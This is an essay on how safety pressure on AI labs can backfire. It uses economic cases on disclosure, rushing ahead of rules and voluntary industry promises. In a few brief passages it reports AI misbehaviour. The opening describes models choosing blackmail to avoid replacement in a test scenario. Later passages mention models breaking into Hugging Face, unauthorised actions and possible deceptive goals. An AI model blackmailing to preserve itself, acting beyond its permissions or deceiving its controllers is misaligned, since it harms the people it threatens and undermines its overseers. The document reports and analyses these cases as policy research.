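The press can punish a lab for running a test that its rivals haven't run. In May 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 had often resorted to blackmail in a fictional scenario, threatening to reveal the affair of an engineer who was about to replace it. Headlines presented this as a problem with Anthropic's new model. A month later, Anthropic published a similar test of 16 models from several companies, and models from OpenAI, Google and xAI also chose blackmail in most runs of one version. Anthropic had an interest in showing that its rivals were no better, but the results suggest that the first headlines had singled out the company that looked for the problem.

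OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026 brought worse publicity. The Guardian reported that the company's models had gone "rogue". Critics were still using the incident against the company in the autumn. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a web page that grades the company on promises it made when it restructured, describes an "uproar" over OpenAI's safety protocols. In September, OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, to the board of its nonprofit foundation. The page suggests that this looked more like a PR move than good governance.

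OpenAI probably could not have kept the incident quiet, because Hugging Face was the victim and could have announced it. Some of the criticism was also about the break-in itself, which would have been as serious if someone else had revealed it. To measure the penalty for candour alone, a researcher would need to compare incidents that labs reported themselves with similar incidents that others exposed.

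OpenAI and Anthropic don't seem to have lost much business because of bad headlines. Two months after the Hugging Face disclosure, OpenAI was turning away new ChatGPT Pro subscribers because it lacked computing power. Anthropic's record share sale came a few months after it reported unauthorised actions by its own models. Customers may have cared more about the models' capabilities, or respected the companies for admitting what happened. Executives who have been through a week of hostile coverage may still hesitate to publish the next report.

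### How scrutiny can lead to silence

The economists Thomas Lyon and John Maxwell explained in *Greenwash* (2011) how a watchdog can make a company less open. In their model, a company may know about its good and bad effects on the environment. It can disclose everything, only the good news, or nothing. A campaign group may investigate and punish a company that publishes good news while hiding bad news. The public can't tell whether a silent company is hiding something or doesn't know.

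Suppose a lab has run two safety tests, and its model passed one and failed the other. The numbers below show how much each choice is worth to the lab.

| What the lab publishes | No watchdog | Watchdog | Watchdog, and outsiders know that the lab ran both tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both results | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Only the pass | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Nothing | 5 | 5 | 2 |

The watchdog catches selective publication half the time, and the lab loses 10 when caught, so the value of publishing only the pass falls from 8 to 3. The lab then does best by publishing nothing, and the public no longer sees even the pass. The lab publishes both results only when outsiders know about the tests and treat silence as a sign of failure.

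Lyon and Maxwell found that companies stop disclosing in this way only under certain conditions. The finding is most relevant to companies with mixed records, because a company with nothing to hide can disclose everything without harming itself. They also argued that governments could help by encouraging companies to adopt environmental management systems, which track a company's effects on the environment, so that it can't plausibly claim ignorance of them. For AI labs, a standard list of required tests could serve the same purpose, as could evaluators inside the lab who can confirm which tests it has run.

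Real companies seem to respond better to scrutiny than this example suggests. In *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure* (2016), Christopher Marquis, Michael Toffel and Yanhua Zhou studied 4,750 public companies headquartered in 45 countries, using data from 2004 to 2007. They compared the share of relevant environmental measures each company disclosed with the share of its environmental damage those measures covered. A company that discloses eight of ten measures looks open, but if those eight cover only 30% of its damage, it is mostly disclosing its less harmful effects.

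The most damaging companies were less likely to disclose selectively, especially in countries where they faced more scrutiny and more exposure to global norms. The researchers' explanation is that such companies attract attention and have more to lose if caught. But the study did not assign scrutiny at random, so other differences between countries could explain part of the pattern. A company that publishes nothing also has no gap between the two shares, so less selective disclosure could mean either more honesty or more silence. Only more honesty would contradict Lyon and Maxwell.

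AI companies' disclosures already look selective in a similar way. Wan and colleagues found that companies published many test results but often gave too little detail for anyone to reproduce them. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests, and a model that has already seen the questions can score well without having the ability the test is supposed to measure. A watchdog would learn more about how far to trust the scores by asking about this overlap than by counting published tests.

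### Which information is risky to publish

Disclosing training methods helps rivals most directly, as the spread of DeepSeek's approach shows. Critics seldom need the full method to judge whether a lab is careful. Some facts about training matter for safety but would not speed up rivals' progress much. For example, OpenAI disclosed that it could not train o1's hidden reasoning to follow its policies if it wanted to keep that reasoning useful for monitoring. A rival that also avoided such training would become easier to oversee.

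The risk of publishing capability levels depends on whether the model has been released. Rivals can test a released model, so they learn little from the developer's figures. Results from an unreleased model can show them that a breakthrough is possible or that a competitor is about to take the lead. But labs would need to share these same results to verify a slowdown. An evaluator could confirm that a model is below an agreed limit without publishing its exact scores or how the lab achieved them.

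Incident reports rarely contain much that would help a rival build a stronger model. But if the most candid lab gets the most criticism, labs may stop looking for failures or stop reporting them. The blackmail tests suggest a partial remedy, which is to test every leading lab's models in the same way and publish the results together. Critics can also help by attacking a lab more for concealing an incident than for reporting one.

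Safeguards are the one thing labs disclose that rivals are usually welcome to copy, though the details can help people bypass them. A safeguard can also be hard to separate from the abilities of the model it protects. OpenAI reported that o1-preview scored 0.84 on a test of resistance to jailbreaks, up from 0.22 for GPT-4o, and credited part of its progress on safety to teaching the model to reason about its rules. Other labs would have to build their own reasoning model before they could fully copy that safeguard.

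## Rushing to act before a rule arrives

Campaigners who push for a new rule also give labs warning of it. Months or years can pass between a serious proposal and the date it takes effect, and in that time a lab might bring forward a launch, a training run or a purchase of chips that the rule would later forbid or make more expensive. Economists call acting early to escape an expected rule an anticipation effect.

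### When it pays to hurry

A lab gains by hurrying if the probability of a rule, multiplied by what the rule would cost the lab, is larger than the cost of hurrying. Suppose a lab plans to launch a model in the spring and sees a 40% chance that a law passed before then will impose tests and delays costing it $500 million. Launching in the winter instead would avoid those costs but add $150 million in rushed engineering and lost improvements. The expected saving is 0.4 × $500 million, or $200 million, so the lab gains an expected $50 million by hurrying. With these costs, it would gain by hurrying at any probability above 30%.

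This assumes that legislators will fully exempt models already on the market, which they may not do. An exemption can be worth more than the cost it saves the lab, because rivals that launch later have to pay that cost and may lose sales to the exempt model. The table uses an assumed value of $200 million for those extra sales. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| How the law treats a model launched early | Gain if the law passes | Expected gain | Expected gain minus cost of haste |
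|---|---|---|---|
| Exempts it for good, and rivals lose sales to it | 700 | 280 | +130 |
| Exempts it for good, with no effect on sales | 500 | 200 | +50 |
| Gives it a grace period that halves the cost | 250 | 100 | −50 |
| Applies from the day legislators proposed the law | 0 | 0 | −150 |

With the extra sales, the lab would hurry at any probability above 21%. Backdating the rule removes the incentive to hurry, but only if labs expect it. Finance ministers often prevent a rush by making a tax change effective from the day they announce it. Safety rules are harder to backdate, because a lab can't run pre-launch tests on a model it has already launched.

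The lab's calculation leaves out the risk that the public bears if the lab saves time by cutting safety tests. In this example, the law has a 60% chance of never passing, in which case the public gets a rushed launch and nothing in return. If the law does pass, safer models afterwards may justify one rushed launch.

### Landowners and woodpeckers

Some of the best evidence for this behaviour comes from North Carolina's pine forests. The US Endangered Species Act forbids landowners to damage a protected species' habitat, but only if the species lives on their land. The red-cockaded woodpecker usually nests in pines more than 70 years old. Under guidelines from 1985, an owner had to preserve between 60 and 300 acres for each colony, which could mean giving up $30,000 to $200,000 in timber sales. An owner without woodpeckers could legally cut the trees before any arrived.

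*Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act* (Lueck and Michael, 2003) compares forest owners who faced different risks of woodpeckers settling on their land. Woodpeckers can travel up to 15 miles to find a new home, so the researchers counted the colonies near 1,199 privately owned forest plots. Government surveyors had visited each plot in 1984 or 1985 and again about five years later. In the researchers' model, an owner makes the same comparison as the lab, and fells early if the chance that woodpeckers arrive and officials find them, multiplied by the resulting loss, exceeds the cost of cutting the trees too young.

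Owners with more woodpeckers nearby were more likely to cut their trees. For a 50-year-old stand, the estimated chance of cutting between the surveys was 44.1% with no colonies within 15 miles and 50.9% with 171 colonies, the average for the areas with the most woodpeckers. Owners in those areas cut their trees 2.5 to 3.3 years younger, on average, than owners in areas with few colonies. Lueck and Michael think it more likely that a few owners made large changes than that everyone made small ones. If one owner in ten cut at 40 years instead of 70, the average cutting age would drop by three years.

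They estimated that the extra felling in the Sandhills, the region with the most woodpeckers, destroyed habitat that could have supported 21 to 67 colonies under ideal conditions. Only 84 colonies lived on private land there in the early 1980s.

The researchers accounted for the age, value and species of the trees, but places with many woodpeckers may have differed in other ways. The number of colonies within five miles had no statistically significant effect, possibly because some of the closest owners already had woodpeckers and were no longer allowed to cut.

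Zhang's *Endangered Species and Timber Harvesting* also found that owners near woodpecker habitat were more likely to cut their trees, and to clear whole stands at once. An earlier analysis, Michael's *Preemptive Habitat Destruction and the Endangered Species Act* (1998), found the effect among timber companies but not among other private owners.

Lueck and Michael (2004) found little early felling in the 1990s, when the government was making woodpeckers less costly to landowners. In 1992 it drafted guidelines that halved the protected area for each colony, and in 1995 it began promising owners who looked after their existing woodpeckers that it would not add restrictions if more arrived. The timing fits the theory, although timber markets and other conditions may also have changed.

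A rush can also be much larger and faster. After North Carolina's regulators proposed stricter limits on draining wetlands in 1999, landowners drained 15 to 20 times as much wetland in a few months as they usually did in a year, according to a newspaper report that Lueck and Michael cite.

### The green paradox

Fossil fuel producers may respond to climate policy in a similar way. In *Public policies against global warming*, the economist Hans-Werner Sinn (2008) argued that producers who expect stricter policies to hurt their future prices will extract their oil, gas and coal sooner. He called this the "green paradox".

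An oil producer can sell a barrel now and invest the profit, or leave the oil in the ground and sell it later. Suppose a barrel sells for $70 and costs $8 to extract, for a profit of $62. At 5% interest, that profit grows to $65.10 in a year, so waiting pays only if the price of oil rises by more than $3.10. If the producer expects a new climate law to limit the rise to $1, it has reason to extract the oil now. When many producers do this, today's price falls and people burn more oil.

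Researchers have found clear effects on prices, but weaker evidence that people burn more fuel before a rule takes effect. Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf (2012), in *Should We Be Worried About the Green Paradox?*, studied a November 1990 US law that capped sulphur dioxide pollution from a group of coal power plants, starting in 1995. Coal prices fell by about 9% after the law was announced, with the largest drop for dirtier coal. But the affected plants as a group did not burn more coal relative to plants that were already regulated, and the coal they bought became cleaner.

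In an article for VoxEU, the researchers wrote that many plants had long-term coal contracts and little spare capacity. Only plants that bought much of their coal at current market prices increased their coal use. The shift to cleaner coal was concentrated in states where plants needed advance approval of their plans to meet the new cap. Regulators can therefore use the time before a rule takes effect to make companies prepare for it instead of exploiting the delay.

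A more recent study supports Sinn. In *Empirical Tests of the Green Paradox for Climate Legislation*, Norman and Schlenker (2024) studied a US climate bill that passed the House of Representatives in 2009 but never passed the Senate. They measured the bill's chances using the daily prices of bets on whether the country would adopt a system of tradable emissions permits by the end of 2010. When its chances rose, the price of oil for future delivery fell. From this they estimated that passing the bill would have raised world oil consumption at the time by 2% to 4%. The daily odds tracked traders' expectations better than a simple comparison before and after a law, but the extra consumption is estimated from prices, since the bill never became law.

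A threatened rule can also discourage investment. Bogmans, Pescatori and Prifti (2023), in *The Impact of Climate Policy on Oil and Gas Investment*, used transcripts of 117 oil and gas companies' calls with investors to measure each company's exposure to climate policy. They estimated that climate policies reduced the industry's investment by 6.5% between 2015 and 2019. A company that expects demand to fall has less reason to build equipment that will take decades to pay for itself. But it can pump faster from its existing wells while drilling fewer new ones, so a green paradox remains possible. Schneider (2023) reviewed the conflicting evidence and concluded that the green paradox is real but that researchers tend to overestimate its effect on climate targets.

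A proposed AI law could create both incentives, hurrying the next launch while discouraging investment in later models. A finished model waiting for safety tests is like oil in an existing well, because its owner can sell it sooner. A new data centre is more like an undeveloped oil field, because strict rules could make it unprofitable before it has paid for itself. A lab with no spare chips, like a power plant with no spare capacity, can't start a training run early without postponing other work.

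### Chinese companies' chip orders

The clearest example in AI is a rush to buy chips. In early 2025, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent asked Nvidia to deliver about a million H20 chips, roughly a year's supply, ideally by the end of May. Nvidia had designed the H20 to comply with existing US export controls, but the companies expected the government to restrict it too. The rush orders were worth more than $12 billion, according to a Nikkei Asia report republished by KrASIA. The Information reported that Chinese companies had ordered at least $16 billion of H20s in the first three months of the year.

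In April the US government began to require a licence for H20 exports. Nvidia had already shipped several billion dollars' worth of the rush orders, so by rushing, the companies got some of the chips they wanted before the rule applied.

The evidence of motive is unusually direct. "Every major Chinese tech company had been stockpiling H20 in advance," an executive at one of them told Nikkei Asia, adding that the industry had widely expected the restriction. But Fortune (2025) reported in February that demand for DeepSeek's models was driving the orders. Tencent, for example, had begun adding DeepSeek to its messaging app, WeChat. The expected restriction best explains why buyers wanted delivery by May, but DeepSeek's popularity may explain much of the volume they ordered.

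Governments have since tried to prevent similar rushes. In January 2026, Chinese officials asked some companies to halt orders for Nvidia's H200 chips, partly to stop them from stockpiling before the government decided whether to allow the chips, RTÉ reported, citing The Information. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls* reports that the United States issued a rule restricting Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips on November 16 and put it into force on November 19. Companies had little time to react in those three days, although any that expected the rule could have acted earlier.

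The rush to buy chips shows that AI companies will spend billions of dollars to get ahead of an expected rule. Chips suit this strategy because a company can buy them quickly and use them for years. The rush is not an example of safety pressure backfiring, though, because the US government restricted chips mainly to hold back a rival country.

### Model launches and the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act also gave labs a reason to hurry. Since 2 August 2025, developers of new general-purpose models have had to meet requirements such as documenting how they trained them. If a model was already on the European market before then, its developer has until 2 August 2027 to comply.

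OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, missing the exemption by less than a week. It could probably have launched a few days earlier if the exemption had been worth much to it. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August, also after the cutoff, though regulators might treat it as an update of a model already on sale. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July, in time for the exemption, but the date alone is poor evidence of motive because labs release models every few months.

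Labs had little to lose by missing the deadline, whereas a landowner could lose the use of a forest for decades. The European Commission couldn't fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026, and OpenAI had already agreed to follow the Commission's voluntary code for complying with the Act. Labs also replace their best models so often that a two-year exemption may last longer than the model is in use.

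The 2027 deadline could instead lead a lab to withdraw an old model rather than document it, which would do little to speed up development.

### Data centres and local moratoria

Developers of data centres may have more to gain by hurrying. In Washington State, for example, a complete building permit application generally fixes the zoning rules that apply to the project. A developer who hears that officials are considering a moratorium can therefore protect a site by applying before it takes effect, at a small fraction of the cost of building.

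Developers plausibly want to apply before a moratorium begins, but a surge of applications beforehand would not prove that they rushed, because applications also cause moratoria. In August 2025, for example, the city of St Charles, Missouri, banned new data centres for a year after residents opposed plans for one. To detect a rush, a researcher would need to compare places that debated a moratorium with similar places that didn't, starting from the day the debate became public. Counting only applications would also exaggerate the effect on AI development, since developers often consider more sites than they use.

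### The 2023 pause letter

The Future of Life Institute published its open letter on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, asked all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted labs to use the time to develop shared safety rules that outside experts would check. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if labs refused to pause.

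The signatories asked for an immediate stop, so labs had no waiting period in which to rush. A possible later moratorium could still have given them a reason to hurry, but no government came close to imposing one.

Labs carried on over the next six months. Google combined its two main AI research groups in April and announced in May that it was training a new model, Gemini. Anthropic raised $450 million in May and released Claude 2 in July, the same month Meta released Llama 2. These companies were racing, but ChatGPT's success since late 2022 had already given them a strong reason to. None of them released a model clearly more capable than GPT-4 in those six months.

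OpenAI may not have had a training run to pause. Altman said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time. *Pause For Thought*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post reviewing a debate about pausing held later that year, reported that most people expected labs to need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run. It called the letter a "watered-down compromise". The debate's organisers couldn't find anyone to defend a simple six-month pause, even though many participants had signed the letter.

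Musk incorporated xAI in Nevada on 9 March 2023, almost two weeks before the letter, so the letter can't have prompted him to found it. He announced the company in July. A pause would have helped xAI catch up, because the limit applied only to systems more powerful than GPT-4 and xAI had no model yet. That gave Musk a commercial reason to sign, but he had also warned about the dangers of AI for years.

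### Would a pause store up a sudden jump?

In the 2023 debate, the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that even a government-enforced pause would probably backfire. Chips would keep improving while labs were forbidden to train larger models. When the pause ended, labs could use all the improvements at once, and AI might advance too suddenly for researchers to find and fix problems. People in the field call this stored-up computing power a "compute overhang".

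Belrose noted that the computing power available for a given price had doubled about every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, it would grow 16-fold during a ten-year pause and 256-fold during a twenty-year pause. But it would grow by only about 15% during a six-month pause and 74% during a two-year one.

The overhang could be larger if labs also kept buying chips. A lab that also doubled its number of chips every year would have about 1.6 times as much computing power after six months and seven times as much after two years. But it might not keep buying at that rate. Like an oil company expecting a carbon tax, a lab that can't train larger models has less reason to invest in the equipment to do so.

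A pause could be dangerous in the way Belrose feared even if it didn't make AI more capable at any given date. Suppose capability would otherwise rise from 1 to 2, 3 and 4 over three years. With a pause, it might stay at 1 for two years and then jump to 4. AI would be less capable during the pause and no more capable afterwards, but researchers couldn't learn from systems at levels 2 and 3. Whether this is worse depends on how much they could learn from those systems and how much they could achieve with the extra time.

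Belrose thought researchers would achieve little because they would be limited to models no stronger than GPT-4. She pointed out that research on controlling AI before 2020 was mostly theory, and she considered much of it useless or misleading. Other participants defended some of the older work. They also doubted that well-behaved language models proved much, because a model could learn to please the people who control it while having different goals.

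Some participants proposed reducing the problem by pausing later, just before AI became dangerous, when researchers would have better models to study. The pause would last slightly less time than the careful developers' lead over their rivals. But Astral Codex Ten noted that nobody may know when AI is about to become dangerous or how large the lead is. Governments could also end a pause gradually to avoid a jump, though Belrose doubted that politicians would manage this well.

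She also expected a pause to move development to less careful places. She thought countries outside the agreement would try to overtake those inside it, and some researchers would move to those countries or work for illegal labs. David Manheim, who favoured pausing until governments had set up a regulator, replied that imperfect treaties often do some good. He cited limits on nuclear weapons and the ban on chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

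Belrose's argument is weaker in 2026 for two reasons. Researchers now have much more capable models to study, so a pause would limit their work less than it would have in 2023. She also expected progress to stay gradual without a pause, but it could now speed up suddenly because AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors. Her point about rivals is still strong, since Chinese labs are only months behind.

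### The 2026 argument over a partial pause

In 2026, Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, made a more political case against a pause. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had proposed a moratorium on new data centres. Leicht argued that campaigners for a global pause were more likely to get a weaker pause that applied only to the United States, without export controls or limits on how labs used models internally.

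He also thought the existing conditions for developing AI were unusually good. There was little unused computing power that could cause a sudden jump in capabilities, several developers were competing, and democracies controlled the supply of chips. A pause could disrupt these conditions.

A critic who favours a global pause replied that a pause was meant to buy time to improve the situation, and that existing conditions were not good enough when nobody knew how to control more advanced AI. The critic also thought a compute overhang mattered much less than the acceleration that would come from AI taking over its own development.

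Leicht answered that a pause would sharply reduce investment in AI, but that governments and companies would still want advanced systems and would look for other ways to build them, perhaps in secret and with fewer chips. If investment collapsed, labs would store up fewer chips for a sudden jump, the danger Belrose described. But a new method that needed fewer chips would be harder for regulators to detect.

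Leicht and the critic disagreed most about whether campaigners could control the outcome. The critic thought that campaigners with enough influence to make a pause popular would probably also have enough to shape the law, and expected US security officials to oppose a pause that bound only the United States. Leicht thought this argument assumed that those officials could delay a popular pause while they negotiated with other countries, but could not or would not block it altogether.

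A reader pointed out that the data centre bill already had a clause on export controls, which is some evidence against Leicht's prediction. But legislators could remove the clause during negotiations. They could also exempt data centres already under construction, which would give developers a reason to start building before the moratorium began.

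## Promises and weak rules that take the place of strong ones

An industry that expects a strict law can hurry to act before it passes, but it can also bargain. It can promise to behave better or help write a milder law, and if that satisfies legislators, they may never pass the strict one.

### The smallest offer that works

In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), the economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett modelled this kind of bargain. Companies first decide how much to cut pollution voluntarily. Consumers then decide whether to organise a campaign for a law. Companies can prevent the campaign by cutting pollution enough that the extra benefit of a law would not justify the effort of campaigning for it.

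In a simplified example, a law would require precautions worth 100 to the public and costing companies 80. A campaign for the law costs 30 and has an 80% chance of success, so its expected net benefit is 0.8 × 100 − 30, or 50. If companies first take precautions worth *v*, the law would add only 100 − *v*, and the campaign stops being worthwhile once 0.8 × (100 − *v*) falls to 30. Companies can therefore prevent the campaign with precautions worth as little as 62.5. These would cost them 50, compared with an expected 0.8 × 80, or 64, if the campaign went ahead.

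| Campaign's chance of success | Cost of campaign | Public's gain from campaigning | Smallest offer that prevents it | Companies' cost of offer | Companies' expected cost of law | What companies do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 30 | 50 | 62.5 | 50 | 64 | Make the offer |
| 80% | 60 | 20 | 25 | 20 | 64 | Make the offer |
| 50% | 30 | 20 | 40 | 32 | 40 | Make the offer |
| 50% | 10 | 40 | 80 | 64 | 40 | Take their chances with the law |
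| 50% | 60 | −10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Nothing, since nobody campaigns |

Whenever the companies make an offer, the public does better than it would have done by campaigning, because it avoids the cost of the campaign and the risk of losing. Even the offer of 25, though much smaller than the 100 a law would be worth, is better than a campaign worth 20. Maxwell and his co-authors likewise found that under some conditions both sides gain from the bargain once lobbying costs are counted.

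They also looked for the effect in American data on toxic chemical releases, using membership of conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation. Companies cut releases faster in states with more members. That fits the model, though such states may also have had stricter officials or customers who cared more about the environment.

In the model, companies take precautions before campaigners stand down, but actual AI companies have mostly offered promises about the future. If campaigners in the first row accept a promise worth 62.5 and the companies keep only a quarter of it, the public gets about 16 instead of the 50 it could have expected from a campaign. Campaigners can start again when they find out, but by then legislators may have moved on and AI may have become much more capable.

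The public's gain also depends on who bargains. A deal saves the cost of a campaign only for the people who would have run it, while a disaster could hurt people in countries that had no say in the deal.

### Responsible Care

The chemical industry made its best-known promise after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in December 1984. The plant belonged to a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide, but the disaster damaged the reputation of every chemical maker. Canada's chemical industry association launched a programme called Responsible Care in 1985, and the US Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted it in 1988. Members agreed to follow codes of practice on matters such as pollution, plant safety and transport. They assessed their own progress, and the association did not punish those that fell short.

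If the aim was to prevent regulation, the programme mostly failed. In 1986 Congress made factories report their releases of toxic chemicals, and in 1990 it ordered new rules to prevent chemical accidents.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox used the factories' reports to test the programme. They studied about 3,600 plants from 1987 to 1996, weighted each chemical by toxicity, and compared each plant's releases with what they would expect for its size and industry. Companies that joined tended to be dirtier than their peers, and after joining they improved more slowly than companies that stayed out. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to maintain without penalties, because poor performers can share in the industry's better reputation without making the improvements.

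In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger studied about 3,300 plants between 1988 and 2001, and tried to separate the programme's effect from differences in the kind of company that joined. They used factors, such as regulatory pressure on a company, that made it more likely to join but that they argued did not directly affect how much each plant polluted. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the estimated increase was equal to roughly four years of that decline.

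The estimate depends on that argument about the factors that influence joining, which nobody can fully test. Neither study would detect a benefit that reached both members and non-members, for example if the programme spread better methods throughout the industry. But their results agree in direction, and neither found that members cut pollution faster.

In a companion study, also from 2013, the same two researchers found a much better result for accidents. They estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of roughly two-thirds. Companies may have taken the safety codes more seriously because an explosion is more expensive than ordinary pollution for the company responsible, and more embarrassing for the others. AI labs could likewise keep promises about visible failures, such as a model breaking into another company's systems, while neglecting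 promises about their overall pace.

In 2002 the association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, decided to require outside auditors to certify members' management systems. Both pollution studies end before this could have had much effect, so their poor results apply to the programme without auditors. Evidence from a different programme suggests that auditors help. Companies certified under ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, must pass outside audits but don't have to publish the results. Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash studied more than 3,000 American facilities in *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005) and found that certified ones reduced their air pollution more than others did, after allowing for their past records. American nuclear operators went further and gave their own inspectors leverage over poor performers.

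### How a minimum standard can lower safety

A promise can weaken safety by replacing a law, but a law can also weaken it directly. Labs sell general-purpose models that other companies adapt for hospitals, law firms or banks, and legislators have to decide whether to regulate the labs, the companies that adapt the models, or both. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) modelled that choice in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*.

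The developer first decides how much to invest in a model's performance and safety. A specialist then improves both and sells the product, and the two companies share the revenue. A rule sets a minimum level of safety for the developer's model, for the specialist's finished product, or for both.

In one of the paper's examples, with the numbers multiplied by 100, each point of safety or performance earns 1 in revenue, which the two companies split equally. Adding *x* points of either costs a company *x*²/100. Each company adds points until the next one would cost more than its half of the revenue, which happens at 25. Without any rule, the finished product therefore has 50 points of safety (25 + 25).

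Now suppose the law requires the specialist's product to have a safety level of at least 40, below its current 50. The developer can then stop investing in safety altogether, because the specialist has to reach 40 by itself. Safety falls to 40, and the developer loses 5 in revenue, half of the 10-point drop, but saves 6.25 in costs.

| Minimum standard | Safety from developer | Safety added by specialist | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
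|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 25 | 50 | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| Specialist: 40 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 38.8 | 22.8 |
| Specialist: 60 | 0 | 60 | 60 | 48.8 | 12.8 |
| Developer: 35 | 35 | 25 | 60 | 36.5 | 42.5 |
| Developer: 30, specialist: 60 | 30 | 30 | 60 | 39.8 | 39.8 |
| Developer: 50, specialist: 100 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 43.8 | 43.8 |

With these numbers, a minimum between 37.5 and 50 for the specialist makes the product less safe. A lower minimum changes nothing, because the developer would lose more revenue than it saved. A minimum above 50 raises safety, but the specialist pays for all of it, and at a minimum of 75 it would give up the business unless the developer helped.

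When the rule binds both companies, safety rises and so does each company's profit. Without a rule, each company pays the full cost of an extra point of safety but gets only half the revenue from it, so each does too little. Both would gain from an agreement to do more, but the developer knows that the specialist, which moves last, would break it. Laufer and colleagues call the shared rule a commitment device and say both companies would be willing to pay for it.

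They prove that in every game with this type of cost, some weak rule on specialists alone will backfire, provided the companies would have invested in both safety and performance without regulation. In the simulations, letting the companies negotiate how to split the revenue did not remove the problem. Rules on the developer alone never backfired.

The proof shows that harmful rules exist, not that legislators are likely to choose one. The model has a single developer, whereas a real specialist could switch to a rival lab that still invests in safety. The model also covers only the kind of safety that customers pay for, but a lab may run its most dangerous AI systems internally, where a rule on specialists has no effect.

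### The 2023 promises to the White House

AI companies made their first large set of promises to the US government in July 2023. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight voluntary commitments, including testing models before release, protecting model weights from theft, and helping people recognise AI-generated content. Nine more companies joined over the following year.

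*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues, broke each commitment into specific criteria and scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was just over 50%. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

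A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, so a company with good security could score zero if it said nothing about it. A company could also score points for publishing a policy that its managers ignore. Wang, Huang and colleagues recommended that companies publish how they are meeting each promise in a form that others can check. They also found some of the promises too vague to score easily.

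There is little sign that these commitments displaced a law. Three months after the first companies signed, President Biden issued an executive order that required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, for reasons that had little to do with how well companies had kept their commitments. The commitments may have made legislators feel less urgency, but no strong federal bill was close to passing in 2023.

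### Promises that depend on rivals

Labs have also made promises in their own safety frameworks, and some of these now depend on what other labs do. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its framework allowing it to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and satisfy itself that the adjustment did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

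Anthropic already had a similar exception in a footnote to the 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It could lower its safeguards if a rival was passing a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones, on the grounds that Anthropic would then be adding little to the risk. Anthropic said it would in that case acknowledge the danger and press the US government to act.

The third version, published in early 2026, went further. It dropped Anthropic's promise, in place since 2023, to pause on its own if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that stopping would not help anyone if competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic also argued that tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that one company could not provide the strictest safeguards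 by itself. According to *Time*, the new policy still called for a delay if Anthropic's leaders thought both that the company was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

OpenAI's clause allows an exception after a rival's release, while Anthropic changed its default before any particular rival had acted. OpenAI's version therefore gives outsiders more to check, such as which release justified a change and whether OpenAI announced it. But it lets the least careful lab set the standard. Suppose OpenAI keeps its safeguards at 80 on some scale and a rival releases a model with safeguards at 40. OpenAI could drop to 45 and still be more protective than the rival. If a new company then released a model with safeguards at 20, OpenAI could lower its own again.

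A lab can also discourage carelessness by promising to weaken its safeguards if a rival does, much as a shop discourages rivals from cutting their prices by promising to match them. Suppose a lab would gain 20 in sales by weakening its safeguards while its rival kept its own, and would lose 5 from the added danger, for a net gain of 15. If it knows that the rival will follow, it gains no sales and still loses 5. But this works only on labs with something to lose. A small company that wants attention may release a risky model even if everyone else follows.

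Anthropic still delayed a training run that November, after dropping the promise. But outsiders could no longer say in advance when it would have to slow down. Each lab may be right that competition is a reason to drop such promises, but all of them may be worse off if every lab does so.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which by then belonged to SpaceX. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general.

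The accord asks for four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026) sets out in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and how well they follow human intentions, during both training and use. Companies should also make sure that their models don't hack into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether someone has fixed the problems.
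3. An independent outside auditor that makes the same check.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone else.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord has no penalties and doesn't mention how fast anyone develops AI. Trump called it "morally binding". According to the accord, it may eventually make sense to turn the four steps into law.

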